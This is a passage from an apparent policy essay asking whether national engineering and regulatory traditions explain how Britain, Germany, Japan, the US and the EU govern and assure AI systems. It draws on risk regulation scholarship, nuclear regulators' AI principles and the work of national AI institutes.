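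Rothstein adds in *Exploring national cultures of risk governance* that the German duty to avert danger is all or nothing, because the state has no grounds to act where there is no danger. Flood defences, for instance, must protect against any flood expected at least once in 100 years, whether it threatens a city or a few farms. Rothstein says German courts have no mechanism for finer trade-offs between risk, cost and benefit. This is slightly overstated, because German law allows courts to consider cost when judging what is proportionate. But expert committees and interest groups usually settle such questions before a court has to.

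In *The boundary conditions for regulation*, Rothstein, Paul and Demeritt (2020) traced how workers' compensation and safety rules developed in the same four countries. They found that each country had stable preferences about whether to use money or rules, and how much to leave to bodies outside the state. They attributed these preferences to how each welfare system controls its costs and to wider traditions of state action.

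This is good evidence that national differences last, but engineers hardly appear in the explanation. The German practice of leaving technical detail to associations, for example, may owe more to the state's long history of sharing public tasks with private bodies than to engineering habit.

### Traditions that change or divide

Countries can also adopt a foreign method and give it a new purpose. British-style risk tools direct effort to the most probable and serious harms. Paul and Huber (2015), in *Risk‐based Regulation in Continental Europe*, found that these tools were attractive in German work safety because so many organisations have to agree on policy. Many scholars had thought that this need for agreement made Germany poorly suited to the tools. British officials had hoped the tools would make regulation more efficient, while German organisations used them to maintain trust and reach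 consensus. Japan's D-Case gave the British notation GSN a similar new purpose.

Paul and Huber want researchers to get beyond "national essentialism", the habit of treating each country's character as fixed. Britain, for example, has no single tradition. British food businesses have had an absolute duty for almost 150 years to sell food that is not "injurious to health", whereas employers need only do what is reasonably practicable. In *Mobilizing risk* (2015), Demeritt, Rothstein and colleagues compared food safety and workplace safety because the two fields share a legal culture, a political system and even some staff, so none of these can explain the difference. Anyone who predicts AI rules from British tradition therefore has to specify which industry's tradition applies.

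The political scientist David Vogel compared British and American environmental policy in a 1986 book. American officials relied more on formal rules and lawsuits, and British officials on negotiation with companies, but Vogel did not find either approach clearly more effective. In *The politics of precaution*, Vogel later compared American and European rules on health, safety and the environment. American rules were generally stricter between 1960 and 1990, but European rules have been stricter since about 1990. The two legal cultures did not reverse at that point, so culture cannot explain which side is stricter, although it may explain how each regulates.

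Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law at Harvard, gives culture a larger role. In *Designs on Nature* (2005), a study of biotechnology policy in Britain, Germany and the United States, she argued that each public has its own way of testing what experts claim. Americans expect open dispute and numbers. The British trust experienced people with a record of public service, and Germans trust committees that represent all the relevant interests. The pattern fits American lawsuits, British inspectors and German standards committees well. But Jasanoff drew it from past controversies, and using it to predict what a country will do next is much harder.

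### How a tradition could reach AI

Engineering tradition can influence AI only through particular laws, organisations and people. Statutes are the clearest route. The EU extended its product law to high-risk AI and kept the presumption of conformity and the notified bodies. Britain's older approach has not reached AI developers in the same way. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers places that host no frontier AI developer, including Britain, Germany, Japan and the EU. It lists 12 binding British provisions relevant to general-purpose AI, all in two laws on online safety and crime, and none of the 12 places a duty on model developers.

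Regulators bring existing habits to AI because most of them were established before they began working on it. Schwab and colleagues identified 144 bodies with a role in governing AI, and about four in five predate that role. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, examined its existing regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, and concluded in October 2024 that they were generally sufficient for AI.

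A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". This is not strong evidence of tradition's influence, because it isn't true only of Japan. Banks in the United Arab Emirates also follow their central bank's guidance on AI, because they could lose their licences if they ignored it. Japanese ministries have similar power over companies that want government contracts, but much less over a foreign platform, as the Grok inquiry showed.

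Most of the evidence on standards committees concerns who takes part. To prove that the German roadmap for AI standards mattered, a researcher would have to trace a clause in a European standard back to it, and the committees' secrecy makes that difficult.

University departments and people who change jobs have had more visible effects, but mainly by carrying methods from one country to another. GSN spread from York to Japan, and moves like Jasmine Wang's from AISI to OpenAI help explain how the British safety case reached an American company. When methods spread this easily, they soon stop being a difference between countries.

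### Five rival explanations

Each of the rival explanations leads to a different prediction, which makes it possible to check them against what governments have done.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Engineering tradition | A country judges AI in the way it judges older machines |
| Location of AI companies | Countries with frontier developers regulate them; other countries regulate the users of AI or only study the models |
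| EU membership | Member states have the same binding rules, whatever their traditions |
| Party politics | Rules change when governments change |
| Competition for investment | Governments avoid or weaken costly duties |
| Novelty of the technology | All countries ask for an argument about the particular system until standards settle |

Neither engineering tradition nor the location of AI companies seems to explain how much power national AI institutes have. The British, German and Japanese institutes all test models without power over the developers, although the three countries regulate older machines very differently. Schwab and colleagues found evaluation bodies in eleven of the twenty jurisdictions they studied, and only the EU's AI Office could act on what it found. A government that depends on foreign developers for access has good reason not to give its institute such powers, but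 the American institute also relies on voluntary testing, even though most of the developers are in its own country. Location is a poor guide to binding law as well. The EU and South Korea require developers to assess risks although neither hosts a frontier developer, while the American federal government relies largely on promises.

EU membership matters most for German and French law. Schwab and colleagues found no binding duties concerning general-purpose AI in either country's domestic law, so those duties come from the AI Act. This is strong evidence against a purely national explanation. But EU product law closely resembles German practice, and EU membership may have spread a German tradition to countries that did not share it.

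Party politics is most visible in Washington. In January 2025, on the first day of his second term, President Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI safety, as *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) recounts. But senators of both parties later defended the states' power to regulate AI, voting 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, according to the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*. Trump, a Republican, still ordered federal officials in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws that they considered too onerous.

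A change of party had less effect in Britain. Labour won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. Two years later, Schwab and colleagues found that Britain still had no general AI statute.

Competition for investment could explain Japan's 2025 law and why New York dropped a duty from its bill. A Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues that Canada preferred to regulate sector by sector because its policy prioritised commercialising AI. By contrast, Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria, most of which have relatively small AI industries, have drafted some of the most demanding bills, though none has passed.

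The EU makes this explanation harder to test. In *European artificial intelligence “trusted throughout the world”*, Paul (2024) draws on official documents and expert interviews to argue that the European Commission used strict rules for risky AI to build a competitive European market. Paul also calls the risk-based approach a "branding device" in *Three worlds of risk regulation*. If a government can compete for business with either strict or light rules, its wish to compete does not predict which it will choose.

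AI's novelty best explains why different countries now ask for similar arguments, as in the UN's driving rules and the German proposals for assurance cases. Schwab and colleagues found further signs of inexperience with AI. The rules they studied list 16 ways to evaluate it but in most cases do not specify a passing result.

Countries also differ in who judges the safety argument, and the novelty of the technology does not explain this. Self-driving cars are equally new in Japan and Georgia, but Japan requires officials to approve a driverless service before it starts and Georgia does not. This difference closely follows older national practice and is the best evidence that tradition, or the legal institutions that support it, still matters.

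### Borrowed methods and missing laws

Several American AI companies adopted the British safety case even though its frank record of hazards could help claimants in court, so engineering tradition does not seem to determine the form of a safety argument. But the companies kept an American way of approving it, in which their own executives judge the result, much as American carmakers certify their own cars.

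Britain's lack of a general AI statute is also hard to explain by tradition. Britain relies on existing regulators for each sector, as *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) describes. Someone who knew only the 1974 Act might have expected Parliament to require every AI developer to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable. A defender of the explanation could answer that Parliament also left most factory boilers to private inspectors in the nineteenth century. But if a general duty and the lack of one both fit British tradition, then the tradition did not predict which one Britain would choose.

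Germany modelled its new AI institute partly on Britain's, just as the Mannheim boiler society had copied an English association. The society nevertheless became part of a distinctively German system of inspection. The AI institute could also develop in a German way, for example by supplying tests to standards committees and inspection companies, but it is too new to tell.

### Nuclear regulators and AI institutes

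Cooperation between countries suggests which differences officials can set aside. In September 2024 the British, American and Canadian nuclear regulators published joint principles in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The regulators classify each use of AI by how serious a failure would be and how much the system does without a person. An AI system that helps to design safety equipment could cause serious harm, but engineers have time to check its work, whereas one that controls a reactor may act before anybody can check.

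No standard covers an AI system that advises staff in a nuclear control room. The regulators suggest that an operator who wants such a system find the closest existing standards, identify what they don't cover, and manage the residual risk. One way to manage it is to add a conventional safety system that existing standards fully cover. The regulators also favour the simplest suitable technology, so in some cases the best choice is not to use AI.

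British and American nuclear engineers could both use this reasoning, despite their different licensing systems. But the regulators did not agree to accept each other's decisions, so if one approves a use of AI, the others may still assess it themselves and refuse it. The principles are neither requirements nor official guidance. The regulators attribute their different approaches to history, politics, society, economics, technology and the environment, but do not say how much each matters.

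The NRC is now working with French and German nuclear safety organisations on AI that classifies written reports of events at nuclear plants. The countries involved have different legal traditions, but the project concerns tools for the regulators' own work, so the regulators can agree on how to sort reports without agreeing on what would make an AI-controlled reactor safe enough.

The international network of AI institutes also concentrates on methods. It began in November 2024, and AISI lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations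 driven forward*.

At that month's meeting in San Diego, members and industry representatives reached a preliminary consensus on good practice in automated testing. NIST (2026) said the consensus reflected much of the American institute's work, and that the institute would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. Agreement on measurement would let Japanese and British testers compare results for the same model. Each government would still have to decide what result was acceptable and what to do about a model that failed.

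### The lack of direct tests

Very little research directly tests whether engineering tradition shapes AI assurance. Schwab and colleagues suggest that governments rely on older institutions and regulate the companies those institutions can already reach, but they offer this as a hypothesis for others to test. *From Models of Capitalism to Models of Regulation* (Tonev, 2024) links American and Chinese AI rules to the two countries' types of capitalism. The countries differ in so many other ways that a researcher comparing only these two cannot tell whether the type of capitalism or something else explains the difference in their rules.

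*The Illusory Normativity of Rights-Based AI Regulation* (2025) comes closer to a cultural explanation. It traces European AI rules to a long-standing need for coherence on a politically divided continent, and American rules to free markets and distrust of central government. Its argument is about political and legal history and does not separate the influence of engineers from that of courts or parliaments.

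The new UN driving rules could provide a better test. If UN Regulation 185 takes effect in January 2027 as planned, British, German and Japanese authorities will assess safety cases under the same text. Researchers could compare the questions officials ask, the evidence they reject and the changes they demand. The comparison would be imperfect because approval in one country counts in the others and makers may choose the authority they expect to be easiest. But if officials still judged similar cars differently, neither the novelty of the technology nor the wording of the rules could explain the difference.

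Researchers could also compare regulators within one country, as Demeritt and colleagues did. For example, they could ask how British nuclear, medical and transport regulators judge AI systems that present similar problems. If these regulators disagreed with each other as much as with their German counterparts, national tradition would explain little.
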